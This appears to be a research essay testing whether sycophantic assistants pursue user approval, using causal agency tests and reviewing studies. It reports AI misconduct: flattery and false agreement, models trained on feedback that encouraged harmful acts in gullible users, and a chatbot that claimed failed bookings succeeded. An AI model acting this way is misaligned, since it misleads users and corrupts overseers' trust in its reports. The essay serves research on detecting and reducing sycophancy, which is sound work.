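1. The decision rule still responds to the outcome's mechanism when the outcome no longer affects anything else.
2. The decision rule stops responding to it when the decision no longer affects anything.

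The cheese meets both conditions. Getting it affects nothing else in the diagram, so the first condition holds automatically. The second holds because the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was if its choices didn't affect its position. The ice fails the first condition, since the mouse would ignore the ice if its own position didn't affect whether it got the cheese. The first condition identifies what a system wants for its own sake, and the second excludes responses that have nothing to do with the consequences of the decision.

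Two algorithms turn this into a procedure. The first takes two variables at a time, holds the rest fixed, changes one of the two and records whether the other changes. It then checks the arrows between mechanisms against the two conditions. The second algorithm finds the agents in the resulting diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.

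Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true diagram under several assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best policy after every intervention. The approval-seeking assistant violates this assumption, because it agrees with only 60% of wrong claims when agreeing would always win approval. But detecting a decision requires less than recovering the whole diagram. The diagram has to include the outcome or a variable on the causal path to it, and the outcome has to matter enough to shape behaviour. The tester also needs an intervention that changes which policy is best and that the system can respond to. An assistant may therefore fail to adapt because approval is not one of its goals, because that goal is too weak to have a visible effect, or because it did not detect the change.

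### The two-by-two test

For the example assistants, the decision is whether to agree, and the candidate utility is the user's approval. The mechanism of approval is the user's taste, which the tester can change by stating in the prompt whether the user approves of agreement or of correction. The second condition requires an intervention that stops the answer from affecting approval, such as telling the assistant that the user will never see the answer.

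Combining the two changes gives four cells, and the table shows how often four assistants agree with wrong claims in each. The last two assistants are new, and each would look like an approval-seeker in half of the test.

| Assistant | Answer seen, user approves of agreement | Answer seen, user approves of correction | Answer hidden, user approves of agreement | Answer hidden, user approves of correction |
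|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeking | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fixed-rule | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Obeys any stated preference | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Defers to any user who is reading | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

The user's taste changes the approval-seeking assistant's rate by 50 points when the user sees the answer and has no effect otherwise. The arrow from taste to the assistant's decision rule is therefore a terminal edge, and the procedure classifies the assistant as an agent with approval as its utility. The fixed-rule assistant has no such arrow, so the procedure does not classify it as an agent pursuing approval.

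The test's summary measure is the effect of the user's taste when the answer is visible minus its effect when the answer is hidden. This is (60 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 50 for the approval-seeking assistant and zero for the other three. A tester who only changed the user's taste would mistake the assistant that obeys stated preferences for an approval-seeker, and a tester who only hid the answer would mistake the assistant that defers to readers for one.

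If the diagram contains something beyond approval, such as a thumbs-up button, the first condition needs a separate check. The tester could tell the assistant that the button is broken. An assistant whose goal is approval itself would keep adapting to the user's taste, while one whose goal is clicks would stop.

An assistant could also pass by using a stored list of responses to familiar kinds of user. Kenton and colleagues assume in their proof that the tester can make an outcome depend on its causes in any way, so a stricter test would include users with preferences that training is unlikely to have covered. For example, a user might approve of being corrected about dates but prefer agreement about names. An assistant whose goal is approval should correct this user's dates and go along with the names, even though the list has no entry for such a user.

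With 100 wrong claims in each cell, the summary number has a standard error of about 7 points for the approval-seeking assistant and 10 for the fixed-rule one, which is small enough to detect a difference of 50 points. To detect a difference of 5 points in an assistant that otherwise agrees 60% of the time, a tester would need about 1,500 claims per cell, or somewhat fewer if the same claims appear in every cell.

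### How a model with fixed parameters can adapt

Kenton and colleagues do not generally count a trained policy as an agent, because it can no longer adapt after training, though this can change if the training process is considered part of the system. Their borderline cases are thermostats and systems trained by reinforcement learning, most of which would have to be redesigned or retrained to respond to a change. They also remark that it is easy to tell people in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences; a language model can read such a message too.

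Strictly speaking, the message does not change the model's policy, because the remark about the user is part of the text and the function from text to replies stays the same. However, the tester can treat the remark as a background condition and define the policy as the rule that maps claims to verdicts. That rule can change from one conversation to the next. The definition allows the tester to choose the diagram's variables this way.

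The tester could also let the assistant learn the user's preferences from experience, as the mouse does. Over a long conversation, the user might thank the assistant for every correction and respond coldly whenever it agrees. The assistant would then have to infer what the user likes without being told.

### When a preference works as an instruction

Having the assistant learn from experience would also avoid an ambiguity in the simpler version of the test. The prompt "this user approves of being corrected" is very close to a request for corrections. Developers train assistants to follow requests, so agreement might fall from 60% to 10% because the assistant is following one.

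Instructions can have effects of this size without any information about what the user likes. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave two small open models a system prompt that began "Try to avoid being overly agreeable". The share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B yielded to users fell from 57.4% to 21.8%, while the share for Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed, from 51.3% to 48.3%. If a tester told Llama that the user likes correction and saw a similar fall, the tester couldn't tell whether approval had contributed to it.

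Hiding the answer from the user helps distinguish an assistant that obeys stated preferences from one that seeks approval, because the first should obey them whether or not the user is reading. But it might treat the preferences as no longer applying if nobody will read the answer, and would then produce the same four rates as the approval-seeking assistant.

A better test would separate what users say they want from what they reward. Suppose a user asks for honest correction, but her past ratings are high for agreement and low for correction. An assistant that follows her request would agree with 10% of her wrong claims, and one that pursues her approval would agree with 60%. For a second user who asks for agreement but rewards correction, the two figures would be reversed. The fixed-rule assistant would agree with 60% of wrong claims from both users.

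### Experiments that vary what users welcome

The closest existing experiment uses SycoDrift, the test set introduced in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. It contains 3,298 messages from invented users, each labeled by how open the user seems to disagreement. Fourteen models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, replied to them. A separate language model judged whether each reply endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correction. The judge found this in 34.2% of replies to users with low openness, 16.6% with medium and 14.0% with high.

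The difference is in the direction one would expect if the models pursued approval, but it could have several other causes. Users who are closed to disagreement may state their claims more forcefully, and a model that gives more weight to confident claims would then agree with them more often. Signalling openness is also close to asking for criticism. The test set balances subject matter, stakes and pressure tactics across the three levels of openness, but the claims may still have differed in how easy they were to reject. The judging model also used the openness label when deciding whether agreement was appropriate, so it may have applied different standards to replies to different users.

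The same study offers a hint that such a pattern could be a habit from training. In the human preference datasets it examined, the preference for validating answers was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model trained on such data could learn to agree with people who sound closed-minded without pursuing anyone's approval.

Other studies change how much the assistant knows about the user. In SycoDrift, placing a short profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An approval-seeking assistant could use a profile to work out what would please the user, but a profile that fits a claim may also make the claim more believable.

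*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreement from mirroring the user's perspective. Agreement tended to rise with any context about the user, while mirroring required context that revealed the user's worldview. Mirroring is therefore the better candidate for adaptation to a particular person's taste, since an assistant can become more agreeable in general without knowing what that person likes.

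All these tests assume that ordinary users like agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers some support for this. Of the assistant personas it compared, one instructed to be objective was the least likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, but users rated it less favourably. It is unclear whether they disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. If they disliked the way it was expressed, an assistant could win their approval by correcting them more gracefully, and a tester who recorded only agreement would miss this.

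### The user as one source among several

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested the other half of the design by changing who would see the answer. They first examined the user's role as the source of a claim by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources, using the same four GPT-5.6 and Claude models as in their basic sycophancy test. In one version, the user believed the answer. In others, the user had heard it from a friend, or it had the support of a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In another, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

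Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did. A friend's opinion changed them less often than the user's did, so the user influenced the answers somewhat more than another person without credentials. The models followed a source more often when the researchers stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%).

The researchers also put the user in direct conflict with another source, such as a university professor. The user believed one wrong answer and the source gave another. The researchers then swapped the two answers so that neither side always had the more plausible one. When models abandoned the correct answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, often by a large margin.

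These results suggest a more flexible version of the fixed-rule assistant, in which a claim's weight depends on how reliable its source appears. The example assistant gives the user's claim a weight of 1.30 in log-odds. If the assistant's rate of agreement reflects how likely it thinks the claim is, that weight would be correct for someone who answers 79% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The users in the example are right only half the time, so their claims should have a weight of zero. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad see factual sycophancy as this kind of excess weight.

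A defender of the approval-seeking explanation could reply that the professor's answer also reaches the model in the user's message, and that a user who quotes a professor may want the assistant to accept the professor's answer. This reply does not work for the direct conflict, where the user states a different belief. It also does not easily explain why the lookup tool was among the most influential sources, since the tool's result does not come from the user.

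Models that defer less to users also tend to learn less from credible sources. In the comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from credible sources, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 therefore avoids sycophancy partly by rejecting suggestions in general, including some that would have corrected its mistakes.

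That comparison covers only four frontier models and two small open ones, which may differ in other ways. The researchers therefore also tested each model under different treatments, using instructions against sycophancy and, for the open models, changes to their internal states. The treatments that most reduced deference to the user also tended to most reduce the use of credible sources, with a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. The instructions concerned only the user's claims. If those claims influenced a model only by offering a chance of approval, there would be no obvious reason for the instructions to make it trust textbooks less.

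### The private grader

The researchers told the four models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. They identified the two conditions with arbitrary codes and reversed the codes' meanings in half of the prompts so that the codes themselves could not affect the results.

This is the two-by-two test's comparison between visible and hidden answers for a user who doesn't mention preferring correction. The four models behaved much more like the fixed-rule assistant. The user's false belief shifted their answers by about the same amount whether or not the user would see them.

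A model that ignored the audience information would also show no difference, so the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer and whether the user could respond to it. They also added a choice between two options, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. SAFE was always better in other versions, which would reveal any model that simply chose RELAY whenever the user was present. The researchers report that the models understood the audience condition and used it when it was relevant.

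These checks make it unlikely that the models missed the change, but they do not show that the models believed it. A model can apply a scoring rule correctly while suspecting that the situation is a test.

### What the result leaves open

In both audience conditions, the researchers told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score. When the prompt offered the choice between RELAY and SAFE, they also told it that the user's reactions would never affect its score, training or reward. In terms of terminal edges, they cut the link from approval to anything beyond it. A model that wants approval for its own sake should still try to please a user who can see the answer. But a model that pleases users only because doing so usually earns high scores would have no reason to please them in either condition.

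The experiment is therefore evidence that the assistant does not seek approval as a final goal when answering factual questions, but much weaker evidence that it does not seek approval as a means to reward. To test the second possibility, the researchers would have to tell the model that the user's rating determines its score when the user sees the answer, and compare this with a condition in which the answer is hidden and the user cannot rate it. A model that seeks approval as a means to reward should defer more when the user can see the answer.

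The grader is also an audience. It judges the answer in both conditions, so a model that mainly seeks its evaluator's approval would have the same reason to be accurate in each. Removing every audience would be hard, because a model can always treat its output as something that will be read. It would be more useful to add a second grader with different standards, such as one that rewards agreement with the user, to show whose approval the model seeks.

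The models also had little opportunity to please anyone, because they replied with the letter of an answer option, which leaves no room for praise, tact or a softened correction. Praise might behave differently from agreement, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that the two can be changed separately inside a model.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied judgements of people's conduct, where approval seems more likely to matter. They showed seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The models first commented on "the narrator" of each post and later replied to the same post as a message from the user. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. The reverse change was much rarer (4.0% for Llama),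 so random variation does not explain the difference.

Telling the models about the user's feelings increased the effect. The share of withheld criticism rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user had been feeling lonely and 7.8 when the user had been joyful. For controversial opinions, the user's negative feelings often made the models avoid taking a position. GPT-4o moved from disagreement to no position 63.2 percentage points more often when the user had been angry. This shift could be an attempt to avoid disapproval, or a habit of tact learned from how people write to someone who is upset.

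Li, Menon and colleagues define sycophancy as the gap between a model's independent judgement and what it tells the user, following a theory of how people ingratiate themselves with others. Their experiment establishes such a gap. It changes whether the reader is also the person under discussion, but it does not hide any answers. It also changes the request. Only the first version asks for an evaluation, so a model might leave out a criticism because nobody asked for it.

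### Weights that sycophancy shares with other updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also looked for a common cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it had given in to a user whose position was unsupported. They estimated how much each weight contributed to these replies, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the remaining weights to zero, or about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

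On new questions from the same datasets, with the user's claims worded the same way, Llama then gave in 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Most general abilities stayed close to their original level.

The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although no such source appeared in the examples. When a reliable source asserted the correct answer to a question that Llama had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86 instead of 6.14. In Qwen, they rose by 18.72 instead of 24.86. The researchers then repeated the search for weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights they found, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also among those found for sycophancy. When they searched using factual recall instead, the overlap was only about 1%.

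This is good evidence that deference to users and learning from other sources share some machinery. But in repeat sycophancy searches with new examples, 70% to 85% of the selected weights were the same. The overlap with reliable sources was much lower, so some of the machinery may be specific to users. Much of the yielding also remained after the removal. The intervention did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback either. Llama's average positivity score barely changed, from 49.4% to 49.9%, and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%.

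One of the researchers' tests fits the evidence account less well. To check that the removal worked for other kinds of pressure, they used prompts in which the user expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Before the removal, Llama yielded to these prompts 57.7% of the time and Qwen 73.6%, compared with 57.4% and 51.3% for the original claims. A user's wish for a particular answer shows what would please them, but it is not evidence about a science question. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that models may weigh users' wants as information, as they do users' beliefs. For Qwen, a wish for approval or a habit of granting requests seems at least as plausible an explanation.

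### The cells that remain empty

For factual questions, the evidence covers three of the four cells, but it comes from different models and methods.

| | User says nothing about correction, or approves of agreement | User approves of correction |
|---|---|---|
| User sees the answer | Standard sycophancy tests | Users open to disagreement in SycoDrift, with possible differences in claims and grading |
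| User cannot see the answer | Private-grader condition in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad | No experiment found |

Nobody can calculate the summary number for a real assistant without the fourth cell. For factual sycophancy, the private-grader result still favours the provisional verdict that the four frontier models have not been shown to adapt their answers to win the user's approval, as the causal definition requires. For praise and feedback, there appear to be no data in either hidden cell. The biased-feedback experiments by Sharma and colleagues varied whether users liked a text, but the user was always the apparent reader, and a user's liking for a poem is also weak evidence that it is good.

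A modest extension of the existing experiments would fill much of the gap. The private-grader prompts used only a statement of belief, and the prompts about what would please the user never said that the answer would be hidden. A tester could combine them by telling a model whether the user would be pleased to hear it endorse or reject a certain wrong answer, and whether the user will see the reply. The approval-seeking assistant would follow the user's wishes only when the user would see the reply. An assistant that treats the wishes as requests would probably follow them in both cases, and the fixed-rule assistant would ignore them.

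## Testing the assistant together with its training

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, and the room would get colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

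Kenton and colleagues count a policy trained by reinforcement learning as an agent only when considered together with its training, because the training would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This could also be true of a sycophantic assistant. The fixed-rule assistant ignores what its users like, but it may have learned its rule because the people who rated its answers liked agreement.

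### Retraining the fixed-rule assistant

To test the larger system, a tester changes what the raters approve of throughout a training run and compares the resulting policies. The run corresponds to the many trials in which the mouse learns where the cheese usually is.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use a standard formula for the policy that preference training would ideally produce:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

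Here π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward, β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the only possible answers are to agree or disagree, training changes the log-odds of agreeing by β times the difference in reward between agreeing and disagreeing.

Suppose the fixed-rule assistant agreed with 29% of wrong claims before preference training, which is a log-odds of −0.90. Training with raters who reward agreement adds 1.30 to the log-odds, raising the rate to 60%. If the raters reward correction equally strongly instead, training subtracts 1.30 and the rate falls to 10%. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the rate stays at 29%.

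| Agreement with wrong claims after training | Raters like agreement | Raters like correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the answer | 60% | 10% |
| Reward ignores the answer | 29% | 29% |

The raters' taste makes a difference of 50 points in the top row and none in the bottom row. The summary number is therefore 50, the same as for the approval-seeking assistant in the two-by-two test. But the deployed fixed-rule assistant scored zero.

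Training of this kind can only make answers the model could already give more or less likely. If the original model had agreed with just 1% of wrong claims, training with the same raters would have raised the rate to only 3.6%. According to the formula, if it had never agreed with a wrong claim, no raters could have taught it to.

### From the answer to the reward

Suppose the reward is the user's own rating. In the causal diagram, the assistant's answer affects the user's beliefs and mood, these affect approval, and approval determines the reward. Another arrow runs directly from the answer to approval, because people can like the wording of an answer that changes neither their beliefs nor their mood. The user's prior beliefs also affect approval, but the answer can't change them.

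Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive to identify the variables that are worth influencing in such a diagram. Let U be the utility and X_d the value that variable X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take account of what the decision-maker has observed. In words, the analyst keeps the actual answer but gives X the value that a different answer would have produced. If this changes the expected utility, there is an incentive to control X.

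For example, suppose agreement leaves a user in a good mood 90% of the time and correction does so 40% of the time. The user approves of an agreeing answer 90% of the time when in a good mood and 50% when in a bad one. Corrections win less approval in either mood, so agreeing is the best policy, and it wins approval 86% of the time. If the user read the same agreeing answer in the mood that a correction would have caused, approval would fall to 66%. This 20-point difference means there is an instrumental control incentive on mood.

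Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision through that variable to the utility. The user's later belief, mood and approval all satisfy this condition. The user's earlier belief does not, because the decision cannot affect it, though controlling it would be useful if possible. A side effect, such as the user repeating the false claim to a friend, satisfies the condition only if the friend's reaction changes the rating. The diagram does not show how strong these incentives are.

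Under the causal definition, the utility of the larger system is the reward, and approval is only a means to it. If the developer based the reward on a fact-checker's verdict, training would no longer adjust the assistant to what users like. But which variable is labeled the utility depends on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the true utility is missing, their procedure will label the variables that lead to it as utilities. A tester who left out the reward would therefore conclude that approval was the system's utility, not a means to it.

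### When a model stands in for the user

In most preference training, a reward model, rather than the user, scores the text of each answer. The user's mood and later beliefs then don't affect the score, so the diagram no longer shows an incentive to influence them. A similar example about a recommender system shows why this can be misleading.

A recommender that earns reward for clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions if this makes them click more. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions would not increase the predicted clicks, so the incentive would disappear.

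Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the developers obtained the user model. Developers usually train it on past clicks, which already reflect how recommended posts changed people's opinions. If people reacted differently, the data would differ, and so would the user model and the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user, even though the simpler diagram shows no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts, for instance by estimating the clicks each post would get if shown alone.

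A reward model resembles the user model in this example. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so their ratings include any effect its flattery had on them. If flattery makes them more generous, the reward model learns to score it highly and the assistant learns to produce it. Raters' reactions can therefore shape the trained assistant's behavior even if it doesn't predict how the current user will react.

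Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares a mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. Independent raters would share the mistake less often.

### An incentive is not yet a goal

An instrumental control incentive is a property of a task, and an analyst can identify it before a model is trained. It exists when optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. The two have the same graphical criteria, so a diagram's shape cannot show that a system with the incentive also has the intention.

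The same training could have produced either example assistant. If all raters like agreement, both assistants win approval in 75% of conversations, so approval provides no basis for favouring either in training. If half of them like correction and the prompt shows which half, the approval-seeking assistant wins approval 82.5% of the time and the fixed-rule assistant 70%. If only 2% like correction, the gap shrinks to half a percentage point. Whether such a small advantage would affect the outcome of training is an empirical question.

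### Experiments on the reward

In early evidence from preference data, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This finding describes what raters prefer, but showing whether the assistant's policy follows those preferences would require changing them and checking whether the policy changes too.

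Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia compared prompts where the reward favours agreement with prompts where it favours correction. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer to a question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

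They then sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on questions where the reward model favoured correction. The selection procedure was the same for both groups of questions, so its effect on sycophancy depended on the reward model's preferences. However, the two groups contained different questions, and the procedure selects among a model's answers without retraining it. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

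The reward may not favour agreement even if most raters do. In the simplest case analysed, it favours agreement only if the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one is positive. Suppose raters prefer agreement with probability 60% in nine pairs out of ten, and correction with probability 99% in the tenth. The average is −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

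This analysis also suggests that a developer can cancel the reward model's bias by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. For the fixed-rule assistant, a penalty equal to the difference in reward would keep agreement with wrong claims at 29%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that a suitable penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model to test it.

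### Training on users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on user feedback, which used small models. The researchers repeatedly trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

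In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some users were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval through harmful behaviour. In this setting, they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

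The researchers then asked whether the word "gullible" had given the model too obvious a clue. In one variation, half the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them from the others only by favourite colour. Gameable users had a lucky red armband, for example, and other users a blue stress ball. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility.

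Liking red doesn't suggest that a person wants bad advice, so the model could have learned the connection only from the ratings. This is good evidence that the training process adapts to what users reward. The trained model, however, may just follow a fixed rule, "encourage people who like red", and give different users different answers because its inputs differ.

If the notes were counted as background conditions, as in the two-by-two test, the model would appear to adapt to each user's taste, but a stored list with one entry for each colour would produce the same answers. To test whether the trained model pursues approval, a tester could tell it that people who like red now hate encouragement. The model would stop encouraging them if it pursued approval and continue if it followed the colour rule. Williams and colleagues do not report such a test.

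In another variation, all users began with the same message, and the model had to infer the type of user from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. This comes closer to adaptation within the trained model, because evidence about the user became available only during the conversation. However, training had covered both types of user, so the model may have learned which user replies to answer with encouragement without representing approval as a goal.

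The model's written reasoning is inconclusive. In it, the model nearly always justified harmful advice by claiming it was good for the user, and rarely gave openly harmful motives. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The evidence of goal-directedness is stronger for the training process. In a setting where a chatbot's booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of making the booking. When one way of getting good ratings was blocked, training replaced it with another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looked for a similar substitution between agreement and praise in a model that had already been trained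 and did not find it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with a changed reward. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that its changes, including a new reward for thumbs-up ratings, weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Suppose the original reward favours correction by one point and the thumbs ratings favour agreement by two. A weighted average of the two rewards favours agreement once the ratings have more than a third of the weight. A developer can therefore make an assistant sycophantic without removing the reward for accuracy.

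Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare how people react to different versions. A creation process that includes such decisions can select for approval even if the reward does not.

The GPT‑4o case supports the view that an assistant and its training together respond to approval, but it was not a controlled experiment. The withdrawal was also part of the larger system's response, since users complained and OpenAI changed the assistant. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

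### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training cannot explain sycophancy that a model had before that training began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy at successive training stages in five model families. Each family begins with a base model, trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

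The researchers measured how far a suggestion moved a model towards a wrong answer, and separately how firmly the model had held the right one. A firm model may keep its answer even when the user's claim influences it as much as it influences a less firm one. Every base model already moved towards claims in the prompt. Base models also ranked claims by source and wording much as the released models trained from them did, with the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons.

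In conversation, by contrast, the later versions often abandoned their answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while the three base models that could be tested mostly kept theirs. In the Tülu-3 family, giving way was most common after supervised fine-tuning and became less common after preference optimisation. In OLMo-2, it increased at every later stage.

Several released models also changed high-confidence answers almost as often as uncertain ones when the user named an alternative. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighed the user's claim as evidence should change uncertain answers more often. A fixed rule such as "give way when contradicted" would produce the same pattern.

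Most of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the training stages may have different effects in larger assistants. The results still limit how much the training process can explain, because base models defer to users' claims before any rater has rewarded them for it. Preference training can then strengthen or weaken this deference.

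### Does every tool become part of an agent?

If a thermostat and its designers form an agent, so do a hammer and its makers, because the makers would have designed the hammer differently if nails were made of glass. Almost any designed object passes this test, so saying that an assistant and its training form an agent might mean little more than that somebody made the assistant for a purpose.

The argument about thermostats seems to commit Kenton and colleagues to accepting the hammer. But one can ask a narrower question, which is whether the system would still adapt if its designers were not part of it and were not told about the change. The thermostat would stay the same, because only its designers could have adapted it. The assistant would still change if its raters' taste changed, because the training algorithm responds to ratings whether or not anyone understands what they reward. In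 the colour experiment, the algorithm could have found the connection between red and good ratings even if none of the researchers had known about it.

This reply separates the assistant from the hammer, but including the creation process still has a stranger consequence. If preference training produced one assistant and a programmer happened to write down the same parameters for another, both would answer every prompt with the same probabilities, yet only the first would belong to a system that had adapted to raters. This difference is irrelevant to predicting an assistant's next answer, but it matters to a developer who wants the next version to be less sycophantic, because new raters would change what the training process produces and would leave the programmer's numbers unchanged.

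## Why the criteria give different verdicts

The table applies the four criteria to five systems. Each row names the goal being assessed, since a system may pursue one outcome and ignore another.

| System (candidate goal) | Intentional stance | Compression | Robustness | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule assistant (user approval) | Weakly: approval predicts its answers to ordinary users better than accuracy does | No: with varied users, a short rule beats the goal | Mixed: it keeps approval when users change sides, but not when their tastes change | No: users' tastes do not affect its answers |
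| Approval-seeking assistant (user approval) | Partly: approval predicts its answers well when users like correction, less well otherwise | Undecided: the result depends on whether rules may have exceptions | Yes: it wins approval after either change | Yes: its answers follow users' tastes, but only if users will see them |
| Four frontier assistants of 2026, on factual questions (user approval) | Untested: no score with approval measured separately | Untested: no comparison of description lengths | Untested: pushback studies record agreement, not approval | Not shown: hiding the answer from the user made little difference |
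| Model trained to please reward models (reward-model score) | Provisionally yes: the goal predicts behaviour outside the training examples | Undecided: the goal is shorter only if the observer already knows the 52 biases | Untested: no change to what reward models prefer | Untested: no change to its beliefs about reward models |
| Assistant with its training (high ratings) | Untested: ratings seem to predict the policy, but there is no score | Untested: no comparison of description lengths | Yes, in small models: training found a new route to good ratings when researchers blocked one | Provisionally yes: in small models, the policy came to match what different users reward |

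### Where the disagreements come from

The fixed-rule assistant qualifies weakly as an agent under the intentional stance and does not qualify under the causal definition. The intentional stance requires only that approval predict how the assistant answers ordinary users, which it does. The causal definition concerns what the assistant would do if approval depended on something else, and a record of ordinary conversations cannot show this.

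The robustness verdicts on the two example assistants depend on which disturbances the tester tries. Both assistants recover fully when users change sides. If users start to prefer correction to agreement, repeating the old answers wins approval 65% of the time, down from 75%. The fixed-rule assistant stays at 65%, so its recovery score R is 0. The approval-seeking assistant rises to 90%, which gives R = (90 − 65) / (75 − 65) = 2.5. It exceeds its original 75% because users now reward accuracy, and it is usually accurate.

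The causal criterion does not count the fixed-rule assistant alone as an agent, but it does count the assistant together with its training process, because only the larger system can adapt to its raters. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. When they apply it to a person and a robot that share one utility, which depends on preferences only the person can observe, it wrongly treats the two as a single agent. It could make the same mistake with a user and an assistant that both act to get answers the user likes.

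For the frontier assistants, the robustness and causal verdicts differ because the experiments measured different variables. The pushback studies would show strong robustness if agreement were the target, since most of the models ended up endorsing most of the false beliefs, but the simulated users never expressed approval. The private-grader experiment instead changed whether the user could react.

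Agreement is also an unreliable measure of approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated conversations with a more sycophantic version of a model as slightly less useful and enjoyable than conversations with the ordinary version. They may still like some sycophancy, since the ordinary version was already somewhat sycophantic. If approval peaks at a moderate level of agreement, an assistant that agrees with 75% of claims might win more approval than one that always agrees.

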